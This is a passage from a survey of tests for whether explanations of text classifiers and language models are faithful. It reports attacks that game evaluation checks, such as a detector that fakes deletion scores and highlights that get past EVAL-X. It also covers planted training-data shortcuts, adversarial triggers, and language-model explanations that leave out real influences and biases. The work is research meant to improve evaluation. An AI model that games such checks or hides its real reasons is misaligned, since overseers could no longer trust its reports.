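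Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. On SST-2, setting the embeddings of removed words to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing the words with the blank marker. Cutting the words out lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than making the model ignore them. The result of a deletion test can therefore depend on how the experimenter removes the words.

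They propose including texts with missing words in the training data, which lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. It also changed the explanation scores. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the confidence of standard models by 52 points and that of the retrained models by 36. But retraining produces a different classifier from the one being explained. It could also make an appended-text test useless, since Naik and colleagues' retrained model had largely learned to handle one particular phrase.

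Hsia and colleagues showed that a deletion score can rise sharply without a change in the classifier's performance on ordinary text. They trained a detector to recognise texts with words missing and attached it to an existing film-review classifier. The combined system passed complete reviews to the original classifier but gave invented probabilities for incomplete ones. Its F1 score on complete reviews remained 92.4, while the deletion score rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random highlights. Nobody would build such a system by accident, but it demonstrates the "zoning" argument on a real model, with words deleted rather than added.

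### Is a fluent sentence less strange?

A defender of the appended-text test can reply that it avoids the worst of this problem. Mor and colleagues left each document intact and added a grammatical sentence of common words, whereas a deletion test leaves gaps where words were removed.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, provide some evidence for this. They altered film-review sentences and counted a sentence as strange if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences, so about 1% of unaltered sentences would count as strange. For a version of Google's Gemma model trained to follow instructions, erasing the words that an explanation method highlighted made between 20% and 81% of sentences strange, depending on the method. Replacing those words with an unknown-word marker made at least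 97% strange. When another language model filled the gaps with fluent text, between 1% and 11% were strange.

However, for a Gemma model they had trained on the classification task, no kind of alteration made more than 2.3% of sentences strange. Mor and colleagues' classifiers were also trained for their tasks, so fluency may have been less of an advantage for them. Hase and colleagues found that filling gaps with a language model's suggestions often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best alternative. They took low accuracy as a sign of strangeness, but a fluent replacement may also change the right answer, so this result is hard to interpret.

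Fluent text can also be atypical. A tweet about baking that ends with a remark about crude oil prices is unlike anything in the training data, even if each sentence is ordinary by itself. One could check this by using a language model to measure how improbable the lengthened documents are, compared with the originals and with the versions that contain the substitute word.

The reply is partly right. An appended sentence is probably a fairer input than a text full of gaps, and comparing it with a matched sentence controls for some of the strangeness they share. But even if every lengthened document looked perfectly natural, the experiment would still measure the effect of adding the word.

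### Two test sets for one feature

To measure whether a feature is sufficient, an experimenter has to keep it fixed and vary the text around it, which brings in other features that may be the real cause of the errors. Joshi and colleagues demonstrated this with word overlap in natural language inference. They tested classifiers on two sets of pairs in which nearly all the hypothesis's words occurred in the premise. One was HANS, which was built to catch models that rely on overlap, and the other came from MultiNLI's ordinary development data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

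| Model | Entailment, HANS | Non-entailment, HANS | Entailment, MultiNLI | Non-entailment, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

If RoBERTa-large treated overlap as sufficient for entailment, it should have failed on the non-entailment pairs in both sets, but it got 56.2% of them right in HANS and 93.6% in MultiNLI. An analyst would call the dependence severe from the HANS figure alone but slight from the MultiNLI figure alone. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to constructions that are common in HANS but rare in MultiNLI, such as passive sentences and adverbs like "probably". The model's errors may partly reflect trouble with these constructions.

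Mor and colleagues' sentences are open to the same doubt, since customers may write "small" in other ways ("my small daughter loves it").

### The test partly repeats the method

To be an anchor, a word must meet nearly the same condition as the sufficiency that Balkır and colleagues measured. The anchors method therefore selects words for one kind of sufficiency, and the appended-text test then measures another kind.

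The overlap is clearest in linear classifiers. Lopardo and colleagues proved that an exhaustive version of the anchor search picks the words with the largest product of the classifier's weight and a factor that is higher for rarer words. If the classifier multiplies its word counts by the same factor and doesn't adjust for length, this product is the amount that one added occurrence raises the score, so the search picks the words that necessarily have the largest effect when appended. In experiments on neural networks that take such weighted counts as input, they found that the search tends to pick words for which a small increase in the count raises the score fastest.

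Zhou and Shah describe a general form of this problem. For any test of explanations, one can search directly for the explanation that scores highest. They did this with a combined score that rewards highlighted words if they are enough by themselves to support the prediction and if removing them weakens it. On film reviews, their search scored 0.72, compared with 0.65 for LIME and 0.01 for random highlights. Conversely, for any explanation method, one can devise a test on which it scores best. For example, a method that scores each word by the effect of deleting it is certain to do best on a test that deletes the top word.

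A method that ranked words by the accuracy drop they cause when appended would likewise pass the appended-text test by definition, and would in effect be a search for one-word triggers. Anchors are further from the test, because in the test an appended word has to outweigh a whole document of the other class.

The test can also catch a specific fault in the way Mor and colleagues find anchors. They fill the gaps around a word with DistilBERT, a small language model that chooses words to suit the context. If the program keeps "disappointed" in a review, DistilBERT may fill the gaps with other complaints, and those may hold the prediction in place. Balkır and colleagues trained their language model on inoffensive text to avoid this very problem. A word that qualified only because of the company it attracts would have little effect in a fixed sentence. None of the eight words failed in this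 way, so the test did add evidence, though less than an independent measure would have. (Planting artificial shortcuts in the training data is one way to get such a measure.)

### What a drop does support

If the drop is large, and much smaller when a well-chosen substitute replaces the word, then the word can override the evidence in many complete documents, at least when it appears in that sentence. This matters for a spam filter regardless of how the classifier treats ordinary reviews, because a spammer can add the same sentence. The result also gives an analyst a reason to look for false alarms among harmless texts that contain the word, as in the hate-speech experiment.

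To find out how many ordinary predictions depend on the word, one needs to know how common it is as well as its necessity:

$$\text{share of predictions that depend on } w = P\big(w \in d \mid f(d) = c\big) \times \mathrm{Nec}(w,c)$$

In the toy collection, "not" occurs in 80% of the negative reviews and has a necessity of 0.75, so the share is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. However large the drop from appending a word, its share can't exceed the percentage of negative reviews that contain it, which an analyst can count. The formula misses predictions that several words support at once, so the analyst should also remove groups of related words.

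Mor and colleagues' deletion test provides some of this evidence for their lists as a whole, but they don't report either factor for any of the eight words they appended.

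## What can other tests of explanations show that appended text cannot?

Mor and colleagues did not know in advance which words their classifiers used, so they could not check the highlighted words against a correct answer. One way to get such an answer is to train a classifier to rely on a particular word and see whether explanation methods find it. Another is to build a classifier that predicts from its highlighted words alone. But a planted word is artificial, and a classifier built around its own highlights is a different model from the one most people want explained.

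### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in film reviews and online comments, using artificial tokens that did not occur in the original texts. With A as the token for one class and B as the token for the other, the three kinds of shortcut were:

| Shortcut | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | A text with A belongs to the first class, and a text with B to the second. |
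| Token in context | The same rule applies, but only if the text also contains a third artificial token. |
| Ordered pair | The text contains both tokens, and whichever comes first determines the class. |

To make a training example, they inserted the tokens at random positions in a randomly chosen text and set the label by the rule, whatever the text said. Adding these examples to the original data made the training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting a strange token.

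Two checks confirmed that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On test sets where every text contained the shortcut, the classifiers trained on mixed data were always at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers of the same design trained only on the original data were 50% accurate on these test sets, which is chance level, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. In some texts, the ordinary words favoured the same class as the shortcut and might have been enough for a classifier to predict that class. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

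The first check is much like an appended-text test, since it measures whether inserted tokens can override the rest of a text. But the classifier had seen such texts in training, so they were not out-of-distribution.

The explanation methods then had to find the tokens. Precision is the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method ranks first, for a single token, or in the top two, for a pair. A method that always ranks exactly one token of a pair in the top two scores 0.5. The table gives precision on SST2 for BERT and an LSTM.

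| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

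No method was best for both classifiers. Gradient length found nearly every planted token in BERT but only about half of the paired tokens in the LSTM. These results give a developer some reason to prefer the high score that gradient length gives the disputed token "eastwood" in a BERT classifier, although nobody knows how much the token really mattered.

The details of how a method was run also made a large difference. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, cut precision for a single token on SST2 from 0.99 to about 0.4. LIME found the single token in 67% of the online comments when it used 100 altered copies of each comment, and in all of them when it used 3,000. Each result comes from one trained model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

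Planting can test clues that adding a single word would miss. If a classifier has learned to respond to A followed by B, adding A alone should do nothing, and an analyst who tested one word at a time would wrongly conclude that A was unimportant. But Bastings and colleagues did not test anchors, so their results don't show whether the lists of Mor and colleagues would contain the planted tokens.

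### A more natural shortcut

An artificial token that always predicts the label is an unusually easy clue. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used actors' names as shortcuts instead. It placed one actor's name only in positive film review excerpts and another's only in negative ones, then trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the excerpts. Only 72 of the 24,862 training excerpts, about 0.3%, contained a shortcut.

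They then replaced the original actor's name in test reviews with the name tied to the opposite class. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 54.3% on positive reviews and from 69.9% to 33.4% on negative ones, an average drop of 33 percentage points. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the classifier got every altered test review wrong. Accuracy still fell by 4 points even when a name appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and a fifth of those reviews were in the wrong class.

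A drop of 33 points is within the range that Mor and colleagues reported for their highlighted words. But here the experimenters knew how rare the names were. In a collection like the training data, the names could explain at most about 0.3% of the predictions. This result matches the invented "zoning" example, but it comes from a trained classifier.

Eshuijs and colleagues also looked for the parts of GPT-2 that processed the names. They found a few attention heads (components that move information from one word's position to another) that pushed the output towards a class when a shortcut name appeared. To test this, they ran the model on positive reviews with a random name, but replaced the activity in these heads and in the early layer that feeds them with the activity that the negative actor's name had produced there. Accuracy fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the negative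 actor's name was in the text, so these parts accounted for a little over half of the effect. An appended-text test can measure the size of such an effect but can't show where in the model it arises.

### Classifiers that predict from their own highlights

In a rationale model, a selector reads the whole text and picks out some of its words or sentences, called the rationale, and a predictor then classifies the text from the rationale alone. With LIME or anchors, by contrast, the classifier reads the whole text, and someone has to infer afterward which words mattered.

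Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested whether such models could leave irrelevant text out of the rationale. They added three kinds of text, at the beginning or the end of the input:

- random words from the task's vocabulary;
- a sentence taken at random from English Wikipedia;
- an adversarial sentence, similar in wording to the input or the question but written so that the right answer stayed the same.

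For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable review of a beer's appearance. For a fact-checking example about whether Jennifer Lopez was married, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the evidence.

The random words and Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about one or two points, so the extra length had little effect. The adversarial sentences lowered them much more. The table compares an ordinary BERT model with two rationale models, VIB and SPECTRA, which differ in how they learn to select text. It gives the score before and after the adversarial sentence was added, as F1 for SQuAD and accuracy in percent for the rest.

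| Task | Ordinary BERT | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

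Chen and colleagues summarise the results as drops of less than 10% in many cases for rationale models, against 11% to 27% for ordinary ones. The individual results vary more. The ordinary model lost between 8 and 34 points, and on hotel reviews both rationale models lost more than it did. A smaller drop also doesn't always mean a higher score under attack. On SQuAD, the rationale models lost fewer points but started lower, and the ordinary model was still ahead after the attack. Both rationale models ended up clearly better only on beer reviews.

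Because the rationale is visible, Chen and colleagues could measure more than accuracy. The attack capture rate is the average share of the added text that the selector includes in the rationale:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|s_n \cap r_n|}{|s_n|}$$

Here *s*_n is the text added to the *n*-th of *N* inputs, and *r*_n is the rationale for that input. If the selector selects two words of an added five-word sentence, the rate for that input is 40%. If it selects whole sentences, the rate for one added sentence is 0% or 100%.

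On the fact-checking task, VIB was 91.1% accurate when its rationale included the evidence people had marked and left out the added sentence. Its accuracy was 73.6% when the rationale included the added sentence and left out the evidence. The lower accuracy may mean that the added sentence misled the predictor, but the texts on which the selector failed may also have been harder to classify.

The capture rate depended heavily on wording. In hotel reviews labelled for cleanliness, VIB selected the adjective in "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" 98.5% of the time. When the adjective was "old" or "new", VIB selected it half the time. It had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described, which probably explains the large drops on hotel reviews. Position also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 with the sentence at the beginning but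 only to 72.1 with the sentence at the end. An analyst who tested only the end would have thought the model fairly robust.

Training selectors on evidence marked by people made their rationales more like human ones, but it also made the models worse at ignoring the added text. On MultiRC, VIB's capture rate rose from 35.8% to 58.7%. A simpler remedy was to insert random Wikipedia sentences into the training texts and teach the selector to leave them out, which raised VIB's accuracy under attack on the fact-checking task from 82.6% to 87.0%.

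Added text might affect a rationale model even when the capture rate is zero, because the selector still processes that text and might select different original words as a result. The model therefore shows which words reached the predictor, but not why the selector selected them.

### Triggers that change the highlights

The adversarial sentences were meant to change the prediction. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, searched for triggers that would change the rationale and leave the prediction alone. Their method, UAT2E, adapts the search of Wallace and colleagues and needs full access to the model. It looks for the trigger *t* that does best on average over the inputs *x*:

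$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\text{rationale}} - \beta\, D_{\text{prediction}}\right]$$

The two *D* terms measure how much the rationale and the prediction change, and β, which was 0.9, sets the penalty for changing the prediction. One version of the attack is designed to stop the selector from choosing the words it chose before, and another is designed to make it choose only trigger words. Both insert five groups of five tokens at different places in the text.

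In 200 tests on five kinds of rationale model and five datasets, the triggers generally changed the rationales while accuracy stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues also used SPECTRA on beer reviews to compare their triggers with Chen and colleagues' hand-written sentences. All figures are percentages, and the second column shows how well the rationale matches words that people marked.

| Added text | Accuracy | Match with human highlights | Attack capture rate |
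|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers from UAT2E | 91.7 → 91.1 | 38.6 → 26.9 | 51.1 |
| Hand-written sentences | 91.1 → 76.9 | 38.3 → 37.0 | 14.9 |

The triggers barely affected accuracy, yet the selector picked about half of the trigger tokens. The hand-written sentences had nearly the reverse effect. An appended-text test that recorded only accuracy would have made the triggers look harmless. However, the last two columns cover only reviews whose predictions stayed the same, so they may understate the effect of the hand-written sentences, which probably entered the rationale more often when they changed the prediction.

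After an attack, many rationales consisted of punctuation and words such as "time" and "same". These look like absurd reasons for calling a beer review positive, but they still accurately record the predictor's input, because it received nothing else. A sensible rationale on an ordinary review therefore doesn't show that the model would make the same prediction only from sensible evidence.

Zhang and colleagues found that training on altered texts to stabilise predictions did little to stabilise rationales, and that models trained on human highlights were still vulnerable to triggers. Triggers found on one model also changed the rationales of others, though less strongly. The attack is extreme, since adding 25 tokens to a beer review of average length makes them about 15% of the resulting text. Zhang and colleagues tested only rationale models, so their results are not evidence about highlights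 from LIME, SHAP or anchors.

### Raising removal scores without better explanations

Deletion tests keep the original classifier and are easy to run, so many researchers use them to rank explanation methods. Two common scores are comprehensiveness, the fall in the classifier's confidence when someone removes the highlighted words, and sufficiency, here in the sense used for scoring highlights. If *c* is the confidence for the complete text, *p*_rest the confidence without the highlighted words and *p*_high the confidence with only those words, then

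$$\text{comprehensiveness} = c - p_{\text{rest}} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_{\text{high}} - c$$

Higher is better for both, and their sum cannot exceed 1. Hsia and colleagues raised these scores with the detector described earlier. With two classes, it distinguishes five cases: a complete text, the highlighted words alone for either class, and the remaining words for either class. The system reports a confidence of 1 for "positive" when given only the highlighted words from a positive prediction, and 0 when given only the remaining words. The predictions and highlights for complete texts stay the same.

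Averaged over four kinds of highlights, including random ones, comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on film reviews and 0.63 on a set of yes-or-no questions, while sufficiency rose by 0.05 and 0.20, respectively. For LIME on the yes-or-no questions, the sum of the two scores rose from 0.16 to the maximum of 1. Random highlights with the detector scored higher than any real method without it.

Hsia and colleagues found a similar weakness in EVAL-X, a check designed for rationale models. A selector can encode the answer in its highlights, for example by marking a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. The predictor could then be perfectly accurate without any evidence from the review. EVAL-X is meant to detect this encoding with a separate classifier trained on texts with random words hidden. If this classifier does much worse on the rationales than the original model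 does on complete texts, the selector is probably encoding the answer.

To get past the check, Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical, in the training data, of the class the model had predicted. They used no other information about the model. The separate classifier was 83.7% accurate on these words, compared with 92.5% for the original model on complete reviews, which was within the ten-point margin they had set for passing. The highlighted words were evidence about the class, but the procedure did not ensure that the model had used them.

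Scores can also rise without any attempt to cheat. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined scores from "soft" removal tests, which keep or remove each word at random with a probability set by its importance. Suppose one method gives three words importances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15. The order and proportions are the same, but if each word's chance of being kept equals its importance, the test keeps an average of 1.8 words for the first method and 0.9 for the second. The first method may score better simply because the model receives more of the text.

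Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's importances to a power that makes their average equal a chosen target. In the example, a power of about 0.41 turns the second set into 0.72, 0.61 and 0.46, which also keeps 1.8 words on average. For the two language models they mainly tested, no method was then consistently best at finding words that were enough by themselves.

Removal scores may also fail to identify a bad method. In the random-punctuation experiments of Kamp and colleagues, where no token mattered, the removal scores of all six methods were close to zero on one of the datasets. The scores correctly showed that the classifiers did not depend on the highlighted tokens, but not which method was the most biased.

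### Why faithfulness tests disagree

Two valid tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The toy classifier from the previous section gives "not good, a waste" a score of −5, and it labels any text that scores below zero as negative. Suppose one explanation highlights "not" and another highlights "waste". Removing "not" raises the score by 4 and removing "waste" raises it by 3, so a deletion test ranks "not" higher. But "waste" alone scores −3 and "not" alone scores 0, so a test that keeps only the highlighted word ranks "waste" higher.

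*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight tests of explanations. Some check whether importance scores predict the size of changes in the output. Others check whether altering the highlighted words changes the output, or whether keeping only those words preserves it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because a highlight alone doesn't make clear what is being claimed about the words, so the right test depends on how someone wants to use the explanation.

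This convincingly explains the toy example, where neither ranking is wrong. It does not justify every disagreement, because the number of words kept in a soft removal test is unrelated to what a highlight is meant to show. All eight tests also alter the document that the explanation is about. The appended-text test uses other documents, so it is better suited to checking a list of important words for a class than the highlights on one review.

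The practical details of a test can matter as much as the choice of test. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared explanation methods for a classifier of breast MRI scans and found that their ranking depended strongly on the evaluation protocol. Tests can themselves be judged by their diagnosticity, which *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes as how often a test scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Planted shortcuts could supply these pairs of explanations, where the faithful one highlights the planted token and the unfaithful one highlights a random word.

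The table sets out the four kinds of test by what the experimenter changes and what the result can show.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Question it can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append | A sentence with the highlighted word is new | The classifier and the original document | Can the word, in this sentence, change predictions on other documents? | How many ordinary predictions depend on the word |
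| Delete | The highlighted words are missing | The classifier and the rest of the document | Does this prediction depend on these words? | Whether the gaps had an effect of their own, and whether other words could do the same job |
| Plant | The training data, and therefore the classifier | The rule that links the planted tokens to the label | Does the explanation method find a clue that the classifier is known to use? | Whether the method would find natural clues in another classifier |
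| Select | The classifier's design, and any text added to the input | The predictor receives only the selected words | Which words reached the predictor, and did they include the added text? | Why the selector chose those words |

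## Can added text test the explanations that large language models write?

People can prompt a large language model to classify a document and explain its decision in a sentence or two. For a negative toy review, the explanation might be that the customer is angry because the toy broke within a day. Such an explanation doesn't score individual words and may contain words that aren't in the review. An analyst could still take a word from the explanation, append it to positive reviews and measure the drop in accuracy, as Mor and colleagues did with highlighted words. But the stated reason may apply only to that review and may not depend on a single word.

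Researchers have therefore reversed the order of the test. They insert a word into a document and, if the prediction changes, check whether the model's new explanation mentions the word. Like a planted shortcut, this method gives them evidence that a particular word mattered before they look at the explanation, but it doesn't require retraining the model.

### The counterfactual insertion test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced this test under the name "counterfactual test". It has four steps:

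1. Run the model on a document *x* and record its prediction.
2. Insert a word or short phrase *W* to make a new document *x*′, and run the model again to get a new prediction and a new explanation.
3. If the prediction is the same as before, try another insertion.
4. If the prediction has changed, look for *W* in the new explanation. If none of its words are there, count the explanation as unfaithful.

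With *f* for the prediction and *e*′ for the set of words in the new explanation, an explanation fails if

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad W \cap e' = \varnothing$$

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicts "neutral" and gives the explanation "Not all men are tall." When the researchers insert "blue" before "suit", the prediction changes to "contradiction". The new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", fails the test because it doesn't contain "blue".

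The new prediction is correct, because a black suit isn't blue. A change in the correct label would invalidate the measurement in an appended-text test, but it doesn't matter here because this test compares the explanation only with the model's own prediction.

In this experiment, Atanasova and colleagues trained four versions of T5-base, a fairly small language model, to make predictions and explain them, rather than prompting a model to do so. They used three datasets, e-SNLI (SNLI with explanations written by people), CoS-E (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and ComVE (pairs of sentences, one of which violates common sense). Half of the insertions were random adjectives and adverbs, and the other half came from a second model trained to suggest text that fits a different prediction. The table gives the range across the four versions, with both kinds of insertion combined.

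| Dataset | Examples where an insertion changed the prediction | Of these, examples where the explanation left it out | Share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The researchers tried up to 32 insertions per example and note that trying more could have raised the figures in the last column. Those figures are therefore not the share of explanations that are unfaithful in ordinary use.

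Random words changed fewer predictions than the second model's suggestions, but the explanations left out the random words more often in ten of twelve comparisons. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because random words are rarer in the data. A model trained to imitate human explanations may seldom write a word like "ardently", one of the random insertions, whether or not it affected the prediction.

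### What a missing word shows

The omission of "blue" is easy to interpret because the colour is the only good reason for the new prediction. The omission of "together" in another example is harder to interpret. The premise is that two women are having drinks at a bar, and the hypothesis is that three women are at a bar. Inserting "together" into the hypothesis changed the prediction from contradiction to entailment, and the explanation was "Two women are three women." Since "together" is no reason to think that two women are three, the insertion may have shifted the model's focus to another part of the text.

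Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that the explanation should still mention the inserted word, since adding it changed the prediction. They expect such cases to be rare but did not check. A matched comparison, like the one Mor and colleagues made with substitute words, would help. If adding "happily" or "quietly" changed the prediction just as "together" did, it would be unreasonable to expect the explanation to mention "together" in particular.

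An explanation that leaves out the inserted word can still give another reason that contributed to the prediction. Conversely, a model that passes the insertion test may give unfaithful explanations in cases the test doesn't cover. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that many tests of this kind measure only self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together. The insertion test compares outputs without observing the process that produced them, so it is better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones.

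### Passing by mentioning everything

A model could always pass a test that checks whether its explanation mentions the inserted word by repeating the whole document, but the reader would learn nothing about which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They also objected to counting an insertion as influential only when it changes the prediction. Under that rule, an insertion that moves a class's probability from 49% to 51% may count, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not.

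Their reply was to measure how far each insertion moves the probabilities. If *P* and *Q* are the model's class probabilities before and after the insertion, the total variation distance is

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|P(c) - Q(c)\right|$$

where the sum runs over the classes *c*. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to classes that had none. The score for a model is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). A model that always repeats its input gets no credit, because its mentions never vary. To score well, it has to mention influential words more often than other words.

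*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a prompted language model. In the first, the premise describes a teacher warning her students in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she is trying to have her class enjoy the trip. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 100%. With "exultantly" inserted before "enjoy", it gave "neutral" 2.8% and "contradiction" 97.2%, so the distance between the two predictions was (0.972 + 0.972)/2, or about 0.97. The new explanation mentioned "exultantly". In the second example, inserting "greyish" before "building" raised the probability of entailment from 0.2% to 93.8%, but the explanation mentioned only that a man was sweeping the ground.

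The 2024 study used Meta's Llama 2 models, prompted with twenty worked examples that included human explanations. It replaced CoS-E with ECQA, a similar set of questions with longer explanations. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models when they predicted first and explained afterwards.

| Dataset | Model | Failures on the original test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 7 billion parameters | 32.5% | 0.245 |
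| e-SNLI | 70 billion parameters | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 7 billion parameters | 30.4% | 0.047 |
| ECQA | 70 billion parameters | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 7 billion parameters | 81.3% | 0.040 |
| ComVE | 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The original test makes the ECQA explanations look the most faithful, but their correlations are close to zero. These explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned inserted words of every kind.

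For all three sizes of Llama 2 tested, having the model write its explanation before its prediction raised the correlation used to measure faithfulness on ComVE but lowered it on e-SNLI.

### Longer explanations and larger models

In the 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues extended the test to 75 models from 13 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, and asked for explanations of different lengths. They also tried a simpler correlation that uses only whether the prediction changed, without the model's probabilities. This version accounted for 92% of the variation in the 2024 score, compared with 9% for the original insertion test.

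They found that both correlations give brief explanations higher scores when few insertions change the prediction. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's prediction. The invented example below applies the simpler correlation to two styles of explanation.

| Style | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Correlation if half of insertions change the prediction | Correlation if 1.4% do |
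|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Detailed | 95% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The explanations in each row are the same in both cases, but the detailed style scores less than half as much as the brief one when influential insertions are rare. Almost all inserted words are then harmless, and the detailed style mentions half of them, so these mentions far outnumber the few useful ones.

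Siegel and colleagues' solution, F-AUROC, combines all the lengths into one score. Each length gives a point on a graph of the share of influential words mentioned (vertical axis) against the share of other words mentioned (horizontal axis). The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points and runs from 0.5 (no better than mentioning words at random) to 1. Together, the two styles in the example would score about 0.83, regardless of how many insertions changed the prediction.

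Within each model family, larger models scored higher, and every measure rose with task accuracy. Training models to follow instructions let users control the length of the explanations but did not clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning influential words and leaving out the rest.

The trend may not hold where a model's real reasons differ from the ones people find convincing. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense tasks, in which an accurate model's real reasons are probably also convincing ones. They mention a study of hiring, loan and university admission decisions in which eight leading language models had biases that their explanations left out, including biases based on race, religion and fluency in Spanish. A model could also still game the newer scores by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, the only kinds of words the test inserts, though it would have to favour the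 influential ones.

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the original insertion test to compare ways of producing explanations, with twenty GPT-written insertions per example. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) alters the explanation instead of the document. The model answers a question using only the explanation, edits the explanation so that a different answer would be right, and answers again from the edited version. This tests whether the answer follows from the explanation, while the insertion test checks whether the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer.

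### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would make these models fail when added to any mathematics problem. Like universal adversarial triggers, the sentences had to work without being adapted to each input, but the search used no gradients.

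The researchers began with 2,000 problems and kept the 1,618 that DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without this training, had solved. GPT-4o had up to twenty tries per problem to suggest additions, using feedback from earlier tries. The additions made DeepSeek V3 fail on 574 problems, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 also failed on 114 of these altered problems. People checked the altered problems that R1 had failed and found that only 60% kept their original meaning.

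The researchers chose three successful additions that did not depend on the problem and tested them on 225 other problems, using R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the error rate with each added sentence as a multiple of the usual rate.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 | 1.94 |
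| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| At least one of the three caused an error | 3.0 | 2.83 |

Rajeev and colleagues write in their summary that the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but their table shows no increase for R1 and an increase of about a quarter for the smaller model.

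The threefold increase in the last row also doesn't establish on its own that the added sentences tripled the error rate. R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the second figure counts a problem as an error if any of three attempts failed. If the sentences had no effect and errors were independent, three attempts with a 1.5% error rate would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, against a reported 8.0%. Errors probably recur on the same hard problems, which would make the expected combined rate lower than this, so the sentences may have had some effect. The paper also doesn't make clear exactly how it calculated the usual error rate from ten runs per problem.

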